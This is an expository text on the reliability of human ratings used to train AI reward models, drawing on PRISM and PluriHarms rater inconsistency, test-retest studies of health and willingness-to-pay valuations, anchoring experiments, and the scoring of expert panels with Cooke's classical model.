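A person's ratings can change a lot without changing which option they prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such changes in PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared each person's ratings of similar items and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

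In one example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a chatbot replied to "Hello" with a friendly offer of help, and one person who rated this exchange three times gave it 10, 50 and 100. They call such ratings non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers by people who have no opinion on the question. The idea goes back to Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times often had little relation to each other.

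The 20% and 36% figures are hard to interpret as retests, because many of the pairs are only similar. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 65 had identical responses, and in 44 of those the same model had produced both. In the other 71, the rater may have had a good reason to prefer one response. The rate is also uncertain, because an appendix reports about 55% inconsistency among 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold. Those pairs were probably matched only on their prompts, in which case they include good and bad answers to the same question, which raters are supposed to score differently.

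The 44 identical cases are the closest thing to a retest, but Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They don't report how many identical exchanges received similar ratings, so we can't tell how common such differences are.

Some of these cases may not be retests. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), after the opening turn of a conversation, PRISM participants rated two responses from the same model at every turn, and a model can easily produce the same short text twice. One of the 44 pairs is a reply about investment tips, rated 100 and 50, and another comes from the middle of a discussion about slavery. Neither reply is likely to have appeared word for word in two separate conversations, so the raters may have seen both copies at once and might have assumed they were supposed to tell them apart. The greeting must have come up on at least two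 separate occasions, since it has three ratings. Participants also couldn't see the slider's numeric scores (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024), which could explain a difference of 10 points, but not one of 90.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, meaning judgments that people put together while answering. Of the other five, four appeared to be mistakes in doing the task and one was a real but unsettled opinion. The researchers based these classifications on the content of each exchange. They reasoned that nobody could have a preference about a greeting, which helps explain why they classified every inconsistent rating of small talk as a non-attitude. Classifications like these are also hard to make reliably. When two researchers working with Abercrombie sorted texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones,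 their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.02 to 0.47.

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the analysis uses seven pairs of similar ones. Ghafouri and colleagues judge that in four of these pairs, one prompt is more harmful. In one pair, the first prompt asks for a story about children tormenting a cat, and the second also asks for details of its injuries. Ghafouri and colleagues later classified the 240 "inconsistent" cases, and in about 106 of them the rater had given the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, as a rater should.

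Each of the remaining three pairs asks for the same thing in different words, which makes them a better test. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. They differed by that much in 5% of cases for two harmless questions about the education of bank executives, and in 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person rated 100 and 0.

The filtering results use another measure, which doesn't involve repeated questions. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much the person's ratings varied within the theme with how much they varied in random sets of prompts. People whose ratings varied more within themes counted as less consistent. But a theme can include both mild and terrible prompts, and someone who sensibly rates those far apart will look inconsistent.

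The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13 points higher than those of the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this gap as the effect of filtering out inconsistent people. But if the halves are equal in size, the overall average lies midway between them, so removing the less consistent half raises it by only about 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, in simulated panels of five raters, filtering flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Compared with panels drawn from the full group, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when panels included only the more consistent half of raters and for 11 when they included only the less consistent half, so the 18.6% may combine the two. Filtering replaces a mixed group with a stricter one, but the data don't show that the stricter raters are right. They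 leave open whether filtering improves a reward model, and whether consistent people should have more influence is a separate question.

### Why answers change, and when averaging helps

A developer with several answers from one person will be tempted to average them. Whether that works depends on why the answers differ.

**Inattention** is the simplest explanation and surely accounts for some cases, but it doesn't seem to account for all of them. One PRISM rater gave a reply that only repeated the user's words a 91, then a 50. But careless people should make mistakes on easy questions too, and the kidney participants were 99% stable on those. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters gave identical texts the top similarity score in 31 of 32 checks. Ghafouri and colleagues add that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

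Averaging careless answers preserves the order of the options but shrinks large differences between them. Suppose labelers prefer the better of two responses 99% of the time when paying attention, but choose at random in a fifth of comparisons. The better response then wins 89% of the time, and the gap between the two responses' Bradley–Terry scores falls from 4.6 to 2.1. Smaller gaps shrink proportionally less, so carelessness also distorts the ratio of one gap to another.

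**Random error around a stable value** fits the kidney data best. It explains why people waver mainly on close calls and why most of them return to their usual choice. In this case, averaging does what people hope it will. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k answers, where r is the reliability of a single answer:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one answer has a reliability of 0.6, the average of six has a reliability of 3.6 / (1 + 3) = 0.9. A reliability of 0.6 means that real differences between the items make up 0.6 of the variance in the ratings and error makes up 0.4. Averaging six answers leaves the variance from real differences unchanged but divides the error variance by six, to about 0.067. Real differences then make up 0.6 of 0.667, or 90%. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so an answer that is too high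 doesn't change the chance that the next one will be too high. People violate this assumption when they remember their first answer and repeat it, which may happen often when they are asked twice in the same session.

**Constructed answers** can violate it even if people don't remember their earlier answers. A person with no settled view may form one from whatever the question brings to mind, and the same question tends to bring the same things to mind each time. The reactor requests in PluriHarms may be an example. The version that mentions "ignoring alarms" had an average rating of 80, and the version that mentions suppressing automatic shutdown averaged 65. Purely random errors would mostly cancel out across about 90 people, so they probably don't explain the gap. Asking everyone about the first version ten more times would probably give 80 again. But some people may have seen a real difference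 between the requests.

A variation on the earlier calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 0.6 of the variance reflects what people value, 0.2 comes from wording effects that differ from item to item, and 0.2 is random. A retest with identical wording repeats the wording effects too, so a single answer appears to have a reliability of 0.8. Spearman–Brown then predicts 0.96 for the average of six answers. The average is that repeatable, but only 72% of its variance reflects what people value (0.6 out of 0.833), and no number of further repeats could raise this above 75%. If the developer used six different wordings with independent effects, the share would be 90%.

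People can also fail to notice when a choice they just made is reversed. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online workers pick the better of two AI responses and then explain why. On four of each person's comparisons, the explanation page showed the rejected response as if the person had chosen it. People noticed only 9% of these swaps. One person picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after the swap, praised the other response as accurate although it was wrong.

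This makes it risky to treat a labeler's written reasons as proof of a settled preference. But it doesn't show that people would have chosen differently if Wu had repeated the question. They may have had good reasons when they chose and later mixed up the unfamiliar texts. Some of the explanations still matched the original choice.

**A real change of mind** requires different treatment, because the average of an old view and a new one may be a view the person never held. Answers disagreed more between kidney sessions that were further apart, which suggests that some people did change their minds. Keswani and colleagues point out that the latest answers aren't always the right ones to keep. People who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later answers better, or they may have tired of reading about eight features, which would make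 their earlier ones better. The choices alone can't show which happened, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons, though Wu's experiment suggests treating those reasons with some care.

Most datasets would probably show a mixture of all four causes, and a few repeats would help separate them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each person 5% to 8% of their items again, preferably in another session and with at least 20 other items in between. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels costs $250. Rewording some of the repeats would show how much of the apparent reliability depends on the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to rank careful labelers, because a person who agrees with herself 75% of the time could easily score from 55% to 95% on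 20 repeats.

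## Retests of stated magnitudes in health and environmental valuation

Health and environmental economists have for decades asked people to put numbers on how much they value things, and retested the answers. Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, found 164 articles from 1966 to 1999 that reported numeric values for health states.

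Economists need these numbers for much the same reason as the delivery robot's designer does. A health service that can afford either more hip replacements or a new migraine drug has to know how much each would improve people's lives.

### Three ways to ask for a number

Health economists usually set full health at 1 and death at 0. If a year with severe migraine has a value of 0.7, ten such years count as much as seven healthy ones.

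The standard gamble is the holiday lottery with much higher stakes. The interviewer asks someone to imagine having severe migraine for the rest of her life, and then proceeds as follows:

1. He offers a treatment with a 50% chance of full health and a 50% chance of immediate death. She refuses it.
2. He raises the chance of full health to 99%. She accepts.
3. He alternates between higher and lower chances until she cannot choose, say at 90%.
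4. The value of life with migraine is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. She would accept a 10% risk of death for a cure.

The time trade-off replaces the risk with a shorter life. The interviewer offers a respondent either ten years with migraine or five in full health, and she chooses the ten. When he raises the five healthy years to nine, she chooses the nine. If she is indifferent at seven, the value of living with migraine is 7/10 = 0.7.

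When a health state seems worse than death, no number of healthy years is small enough to match ten years in that state. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago* (2024) describes the current solution, which puts ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. If someone thinks those 20 years are as good as four healthy years, the ten bad years have reduced the value of the ten healthy ones by six years, so the state's value is (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6.

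The OECD describes contingent valuation as asking people directly for their willingness to pay for a hypothetical change in something that markets don't sell. For example, a survey might describe a plan to clean up a polluted beach and ask for the most a household would pay in extra tax each year. If the average is $30 and the region has 100,000 households, the estimated benefit is $3 million a year. Many surveys instead ask for a yes or no to a price that varies from person to person.

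### Stable averages and unstable individuals

Much of the recent work on health uses the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes a person's health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Purba retested 226 people from the Indonesian survey that valued EQ-5D health states, in which the same interviewer asked each person to value the same ten states again by time trade-off. *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D* (2020) repeated standard gambles with 21 people in Lebanon. In *Test-retest reliability of willingness to pay* (2006), interviewers asked a random sample of the public three times what they would pay for a hypothetical intervention.

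*Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* (Moolla, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) retested an online survey that uses swing weights. Participants gave 100 points to the most important improvement, such as going from the worst level of pain to none, and scored eight other improvements relative to it.

| Method and sample | Time between answers | Intraclass correlation for individuals | Change in group average |
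|---|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off, 226 Indonesians | 20 days on average | −0.16 to 0.81, depending on the health state | 0.042 |
| Standard gamble, 21 Lebanese | 3–4 weeks | 0.67 | 0.009 |
| Swing weights, 220 Germans | 2 weeks | Below 0.40 for five of nine weights | 0.004 per health problem, on average |
| Willingness to pay, random sample | Three interviews in 5 weeks | "Acceptable but not substantial" | Significant shift after the first interview |

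In the health studies, individual answers changed a lot between test and retest, but the averages barely changed. In Indonesia, 6.3% of the time trade-off answers changed by at least 1 point, which is the whole distance between death and full health. Random errors like these mostly cancel out when averaged over a large group. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 220 people has a standard error of 0.3/√220, or about 0.02.

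Chance probably accounts for part of the wide spread in the Indonesian coefficients, because only about 23 people valued most of the states. Coefficients from earlier retests are much higher. Moolla and colleagues cite intraclass correlations of 0.84 for the time trade-off and 0.78 to 0.94 for simple rating scales. But pooling many health states can easily produce a high coefficient, because nearly everyone puts mild pain above being bedridden on both occasions. Purba makes a similar criticism of the earlier work. A coefficient for a single state is a harder test, since it depends on whether the people who gave that state an unusually low value the first time did so again.

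Two other studies reported results between these. *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons* (2011) found substantial agreement for a rating scale and moderate agreement for the time trade-off after 3 to 16 days. *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents* (2018) found weak agreement for the rating scale, the time trade-off and the standard gamble, with Kendall's tau between 0.20 and 0.40.

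The German survey retested both an ordinal and a cardinal judgment of the worst possible state of health. Participants first said whether that state was better or worse than being dead, and 83% gave the same answer two weeks later (kappa 0.64). They then placed whichever of the two they preferred on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 was the other state and 100 was full health. The value calculated from that placement had an intraclass correlation of 0.12.

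The calculation exaggerates some of the changes. For example, moving death from 20 to 40 on the scale changes the value of the worst state from −20/80 = −0.25 to −40/60 = −0.67. Participants were also inconsistent in another step, where only 42% chose the same improvement as the most important one both times.

This matters for reward functions because a designer who chooses a collision penalty alone is relying on one person's answer. Moolla and colleagues question whether their method should be used for a single person at all. A company that averages the answers of 200 people is in a much better position if it wants to know what the group values on average.

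Willingness to pay looks less stable than the health values, since even the average shifted in the 2006 study. *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management* reports that retests at two points in time generally show significant differences in preferences. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because what people will pay also depends on their income and other expenses.

### One health state, several values

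If a number measures how bad a health state is, different methods should give roughly the same number. In *The Comparability and Reliability of Five Health-State Valuation Methods*, Krabbe, Essink-Bot and Bonsel (1997) had 104 students value 13 health states by several methods. For willingness to pay, the students imagined having 700 guilders a month left after fixed costs and said how much of it they would give up permanently to be healthy again. An answer of 70 guilders gave the state a value of 90 out of 100.

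The table compares a mild health state, which has some problems in self-care and no others, with a severe one, which has moderate anxiety and severe problems in everything else. Each loss is the distance from the top of a 100-point scale to the students' average value for that state. For the gamble and the time trade-off, the bottom of the scale was the worst imaginable health instead of death.

| Method | Loss, mild state | Loss, severe state | Severe loss ÷ mild loss |
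|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | 3.8 | 65.6 | 17 |
| Time trade-off | 5.6 | 72.2 | 13 |
| Willingness to pay | 10.5 | 54.4 | 5 |
| Rating scale | 31.8 | 89.3 | 3 |

Each student was consistent about which state was worse, but the exchange rate between the two states varied by a factor of six. A developer who used the rating scale would conclude that preventing three or four mild cases is better than preventing one severe case. With the standard gamble, it would take about 18 mild cases.

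Krabbe and colleagues found that the rating scale was the most reliable method and willingness to pay the least. They asked each question only once, so this wasn't a retest, and they estimated reliability from the pattern of variation in the answers. Reliability doesn't show which ratio is right. They also found a simple curve that converts average ratings into values close to those from the gamble and the time trade-off, which is useful to someone who already trusts one of those methods.

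Bleichrodt reports that the standard gamble usually gives higher values than the time trade-off, which gives higher values than the rating scale. One likely reason is that the answers to each question also depend on something besides health. In the gamble, a person who hates taking risks will accept only a very safe treatment, which makes her illness look mild. The same illness can look severe in the time trade-off if the person cares little about the distant future, because she will readily give up the last years of her life.

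The details of a single method can also affect the values people give. Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, asked people to value arthritis over ten years and over their own expected remaining lifetime, and values tended to be lower for the longer period. Balázs and Brodszky (2026), in *Do we agree on health state outcomes*, reviewed comparisons of the time trade-off with other measures. The differences were small on average but varied a lot between studies, and the causes are still unknown.

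### Arbitrary numbers with orderly answers

The best-known evidence that people can give consistent but arbitrary magnitudes comes from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products, such as a cordless keyboard and a bottle of wine. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay.

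On average, students in the top fifth by digits would pay $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. The digits significantly affected the amounts for all six products. Although the students didn't have much idea of the amounts, they knew the order of the products, and over 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

In a second experiment, at MIT, 132 participants, mostly students, listened to an unpleasant 30-second scream through headphones so that they knew what they were pricing. One group then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and another for 50 cents. In each of nine rounds, all participants stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60, and the gap did not close over the rounds.

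In both groups, people wanted more money for longer sounds, and the ratios between their prices for different lengths were about the same across groups. Someone who checked only for consistency within each group's answers would have found little wrong.

Later experiments in the same paper tested some obvious explanations:

- **Low stakes.** With sounds and payments ten times as large, and social security digits as the starting number, people with low digits asked for $3.55 on average and people with high digits for $5.76.
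- **No market.** When groups of six to eight people bid against each other, the bids within each group converged, but groups that had started with 10 cents and groups that had started with a dollar stayed far apart.
- **Useful information.** If people treated the starting numbers as hints about a fair price, a later hint should count as much as an earlier one. But after seeing 10, 50 and 90 cents in turn, people asked for 45 cents, and after seeing the same numbers in reverse they asked for 63. The first number had the most influence.

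The ratios weren't always stable either. In the auction, bids for the longest sound were 2.8 times those for the shortest in the groups that started low, and 4.5 times in the groups that started high.

In the experiment with larger stakes, participants also ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. Their starting numbers had no detectable effect on the ranking, though with 90 participants a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The result suggests that asking people to compare outcomes may be safer than asking them to price each one, although a ranking gives only an order.

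A designer could easily make the same mistake. If a template suggests −10 for a collision, she may adjust every other penalty sensibly relative to that number, and the result will look carefully considered.

Replications of anchoring experiments have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak anchoring effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. They suggest that people's familiarity with monetary risks may make judgments about lotteries more stable. But *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019) lists earlier experiments in which arbitrary numbers changed the value people put on lotteries, and others in which such numbers changed willingness to pay for public goods.

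Another team failed to replicate the noise experiment. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, reanalyzed that attempt and found that the effect was smaller in cents but similar in relative terms. It also reports that a yearly classroom version of the product experiment has succeeded. Across 53 experiments on anchors and stated prices, the average effect is moderate. The effect seems to be real, but its size appears to depend on the setting, and a threefold difference seems to be at the high end.

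### Reversed preferences and ignored quantities

The way a question is asked can even change how people rank their options. Offered a 90% chance of winning $10 or a 10% chance of winning $80, many people choose the safer bet but demand a higher price to sell the riskier one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this preference reversal in 1971. The usual explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when setting a price and on the chance of winning when choosing.

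Health values show the same problem. Some people would rather live 10 years than 20 with very severe migraine, because they could not endure it for longer. Yet their time trade-off answers can give the 20 years a higher value. In *Maximal endurable time states and the standard gamble*, Stalmeier and Verheijen (2013) tested 59 people and found such preference reversals in the standard gamble too.

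Preferences can also reverse between separate ratings and side-by-side comparisons. Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment with two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People preferred the first candidate when they judged one at a time and the second when they saw both together, presumably because it is hard to judge how good 5,000 jobs is without a comparison. A labeler who rates one AI answer at a time may have the same difficulty with any quality that has no familiar standard.

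Stated values can also fail to reflect quantity. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Even if each additional bird matters less, it is hard to believe that 198,000 more birds are worth only $8. People may have been expressing how much they care about birds in general.

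When the same person prices several quantities, the price usually rises with the quantity. In the noise experiment, it rose from 28 cents for 10 seconds to 66 cents for 60 seconds, only 2.3 times as much for six times the noise, even though people could easily notice the difference. In the delivery robot example, someone who says how bad one late parcel is, and separately how bad 500 are, may likewise give two numbers that are far too close together. Training would then depend on which answer the designer used.

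### Hypothetical and real payment

People may also state a higher price when they know they won't have to pay it, which is called hypothetical bias. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments of 1.35 across 28 studies, with some ratios much higher.

A uniform overstatement of 35% would only change the unit of a reward function, but the overstatement varies with what is being valued. If people overstate what they would pay for a good cause by a factor of three and what they would pay for convenience by 10%, the good cause will get 2.7 times too much weight relative to convenience.

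Researchers can make payment real with a rule that Ariely and colleagues used for their products. A participant states the most she would pay, the experimenter draws a random price, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than her stated maximum. Her best strategy is to answer honestly. If a keyboard is worth $20 to her and she says $30, she may have to pay $25 for it, and if she says $10, she may miss the chance to buy it for $15.

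Real payment gives people a reason to report their value truthfully, but it doesn't help if they have no definite value to report. The students with high and low social security digits knew their answers could lead to a purchase, but the arbitrary digits still had a large effect on those answers.

Real payment is impossible for most outcomes that matter in AI training. A developer cannot offer a labeler a real collision at a random price, just as a health economist cannot carry out a standard gamble. Zawojska and Czajkowski report that tests of whether contingent valuation reveals true preferences have had mixed results overall, and they stress that people need an incentive to answer truthfully. One way to provide it is to tell respondents, truthfully, that their answers will influence a real decision. A developer could do this too, since the labels will influence a model.

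### What better interviews can improve

Defenders of these methods reply that many of the bad results come from badly run surveys. The EuroQol Group, which maintains the EQ-5D, had good reason to think so after its first Spanish survey with a new version of the questionnaire. In 71% of interviews, the interviewer did not show respondents that they could rate a health state as worse than death. Eleven of the 32 interviewers recorded no ratings worse than death.

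Ramos-Goñi, Oppe and colleagues (2016), in *Quality Control Process for EQ-5D-5L Valuation Studies*, describe the group's response. Interviewers explain the task with a practice example, life in a wheelchair, and software records how they do it. The software flags an interview if any of the following happens:

- The interviewer doesn't show the part of the task for states worse than death.
- The explanation takes less than three minutes.
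- The respondent finishes all ten time trade-offs in less than five minutes.
- The respondent values the worst state at least 0.5 above whichever state they valued lowest.

If four of an interviewer's first ten interviews have flags, the researchers discard all ten and retrain the interviewer. If it happens again, the interviewer leaves the project.

The table compares surveys in two countries before and after the change. A respondent counts as inconsistent if they gave a lower value to a state that was better in at least one respect and worse in none.

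| | Spain, before | Spain, after | Netherlands, before | Netherlands, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 89 | 196 | 107 | 205 |
| Flagged interviews | 87% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Inconsistent respondents | 48% | 25% | 44% | 20% |

The share of inconsistent respondents roughly halved in both countries, but quality control was not the only change. The later surveys also added three practice questions and a chance to confirm each answer, and they used fewer and different interviewers. In Spain, training grew from half a day to three days. Ramos-Goñi and colleagues point out that results improved in the Netherlands even though training there stayed the same, so at least some of the improvement probably came from the monitoring. The practice questions could also explain part of the improvement.

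The new procedure changed the values as well as their consistency. In Spain, the share of people who put the worst health state at or near the bottom of the scale, −1, rose from 19% to 38%, while the share who put it at or just above 0 fell from 39% to 22%. Many of the earlier zeros probably came from people who didn't know they could go below 0. A labeling form that offers no way to say "much worse than anything else on this list" could produce similar errors unnoticed.

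The interviewer's presence seems to help too, which is a problem for AI developers, whose labelers mostly work online and alone. In *Comparison of online and face-to-face valuation of the EQ-5D-5L*, Jiang, Shaw and colleagues (2020) found that 41% of online respondents failed to give the worst health state the lowest value, compared with 12% of those interviewed in person. Online respondents were also more likely to stop after three or fewer trade-offs, which suggests they took the first acceptable answer.

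Researchers can also exclude suspicious answers after the survey, but this is riskier. In *Construct validity of the interview Time Trade-Off and computer Time Trade-Off* (2012), the values arthritis patients gave to their own health correlated poorly with their ratings of pain. After the researchers removed everyone who refused to give up any lifetime, the correlation in interviews was −0.38, so patients in more pain tended to give lower values. Some of the people removed may have misunderstood the task or wanted to finish quickly. Others may sincerely believe that relief from pain never justifies a shorter life, perhaps for religious reasons. Excluding them improves the correlation partly by leaving out a view the survey was supposed to measure.

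None of these safeguards has a proven effect on whether people give the same number weeks later. The Indonesian survey used quality control and interviewer retraining, but individual answers still varied widely in the retest. Purba found that the interviewer remained an important source of the variation and suggests more training and feedback. A fair test would randomly assign people to interviews with or without these safeguards, then ask everyone again a few weeks later.

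## Expert panels scored against known answers

When a number describes a fact, researchers can check it against the truth as well as ask for it again. The designer of the delivery robot needs both facts and values, because her decision about the shortcut depends on its 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision. If nobody has built the robot yet, she has to ask people who know similar machines.

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed, documented procedure for obtaining estimates from experts and combining them. According to *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardize it in 1975, and it has since spread to fields such as volcanology and public health. In some versions, the experts are also scored on calibration questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

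### Four procedures

Suppose three experts estimate what percentage of parcels a planned robot will deliver late.

In the **Delphi method**, experts send their estimates to an organizer without talking to each other. The organizer replies with an anonymous summary of the answers and sometimes the reasons behind them. The experts then revise their estimates, and they repeat this until the answers are close together. If the first answers are 5%, 8% and 20%, and the third expert explains that the robot will have to cope with snow, the other two may raise their estimates.

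Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* that Delphi has no established definition of consensus, and that studies have used anything from 51% to 80% agreement. A version from the European Food Safety Authority avoids this problem by asking for probability distributions, stopping after a fixed number of rounds and averaging the final answers.

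The **Sheffield Elicitation Framework**, or SHELF, relies on discussion to reach agreement:

1. The experts receive training in judging probabilities. A version for health economics in NICE DSU's *TSD 26* adds a dossier of evidence and a practice exercise.
2. Each expert privately gives a median and two quartiles. A median of 8% means the true figure is equally likely to be above or below 8%. Quartiles of 6% and 12% split each half again, so the expert sees a 25% chance that the figure is below 6%, and the same chance that it is above 12%.
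3. The group discusses why the answers differ, with a facilitator leading.
4. The group agrees on a single distribution. If its members still disagree, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views.

The **IDEA protocol** (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) also includes a discussion, but the experts don't have to agree at the end. They look into the question, give a private estimate, see each other's anonymous answers and discuss them. They then give a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the second estimates, usually with equal weights. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) describes a format in which each estimate consists of four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between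 the first two.

The analyst then converts every expert's range to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert gives a range of 4% to 16%, with a best estimate of 8%, and is 60% confident in the range. To get a 90% range, the analyst can multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60 = 1.5. The lower end becomes 8 − 6 = 2% and the upper end becomes 8 + 12 = 20%.

In **Cooke's classical model**, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988, the experts answer separately, often in an interview. They give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each question the analyst needs answered and for each of a set of calibration questions. A 5% quantile of 3 means that the expert sees a 5% chance that the truth is below 3. The analyst then averages the experts' answers, giving more weight to experts who scored better on the calibration questions. This is called performance weighting.

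| Protocol | Contact between experts | Numbers requested | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous feedback between rounds | Single estimates or distributions | Convergence over rounds, or an average after a fixed number |
| SHELF | Discussion after private estimates | Often a median and quartiles | Agreement within the group |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private estimates | Lowest, highest, best, confidence | Average, usually with equal weights |
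| Classical model | None required | 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles | Average weighted by score |

### Steps meant to reduce error

Most of the steps target a particular mistake. O'Hagan, in *SHELF*, says judging medians and quartiles is difficult and unfamiliar for most experts, so a SHELF workshop always includes training. Separate first estimates keep the first speaker's number from anchoring the rest of the group, as the social security digits did for keyboard prices. Feedback and stated reasons can reveal that someone misread the question or forgot about snow. A private second round lets people change their minds without backing down in front of colleagues.

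The four-number format in IDEA aims to reduce overconfidence, meaning ranges that are too narrow. Hemming and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were less overconfident with this format than when asked for the ends of a fixed interval, such as 90%. An earlier analysis of their data also found that discussion and feedback improved the final estimates. But most of the published evidence compares ways of combining answers, so it doesn't show which of the other steps matter most.

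Experts may give worse answers when they take part remotely. Colson and Cooke report that experts in a large remote World Health Organization study of food-borne disease performed worse than those in mostly face-to-face panels. They say the remote format could be the reason, though the panels differed in other ways too. The health surveys had a similar problem with online respondents.

### Scoring one expert

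Reputation may not be a good substitute for scoring. In a review of six panels described by Colson and Cooke, experts' ratings of each other matched years of experience and publication records, but not how well the experts did on questions with known answers.

Good calibration questions come from the experts' own field but ask for something they can't have memorized. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, for instance, researchers asked experts about fish catches for a year whose official figures had not come out yet. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, don't work because experts do no better on them than other people, and a good score doesn't predict good answers in the expert's field.

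An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers to each question into four intervals. If her probabilities are right, then over many questions the truth should fall in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formula that compares these shares with what actually happened:

mismatch = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

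Here M is the number of calibration questions, s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that fell in each interval, and p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. An interval with no true answers adds nothing to the mismatch. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds the mismatch. It is roughly the chance of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's probabilities were right.

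Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and her four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers. The two outer intervals each contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069, and the two inner ones each contribute 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047. The sum is 0.044, the mismatch is 20 × 0.044 = 0.89, and the score is 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten questions, because ten answers can't split exactly into 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

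| Truths in the four intervals | Mismatch | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| 1, 9, 0, 0 | 13.9 | 0.003 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The expert in the last row was overconfident. Her 90% ranges missed the truth six times out of ten, when we would expect one miss. The expert in the second row may have earned her good score by giving ranges so wide that they could hardly miss. The classical model therefore needs a second score that measures how much an answer narrows down the possibilities.

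This information score compares the expert's distribution with a flat one, in which every value is equally likely:

information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

Each r value is the share of the whole range that one interval covers. For a percentage, the range can run from 0 to 100. If an expert answers 40, 50 and 60, the intervals cover 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 of that range, and the expert scores 1.15. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The analyst averages these scores over the calibration questions.

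Narrow ranges usually score higher, but the position of the median matters too. Hanea and Nane point out that answers of 15, 17 and 75 score about the same as 40, 50 and 60, although the first range is three times as wide. This is because the expert who gave the first set put almost half of the probability in the narrow interval between 15 and 17.

### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her information score, or zero if her calibration score is below a cutoff. Suppose one expert has a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.55, and another has scores of 0.0018 and 1.15. The products are 0.457 and 0.002, so the first expert would get 99.5% of the weight even without a cutoff. Information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by factors of thousands, so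 an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving very narrow ranges.

To choose the cutoff, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cutoff, combines the answers of the experts who reach it, and scores the combined answer as if it came from one more expert. The analyst keeps the cutoff whose combined answer has the highest product of calibration and information.

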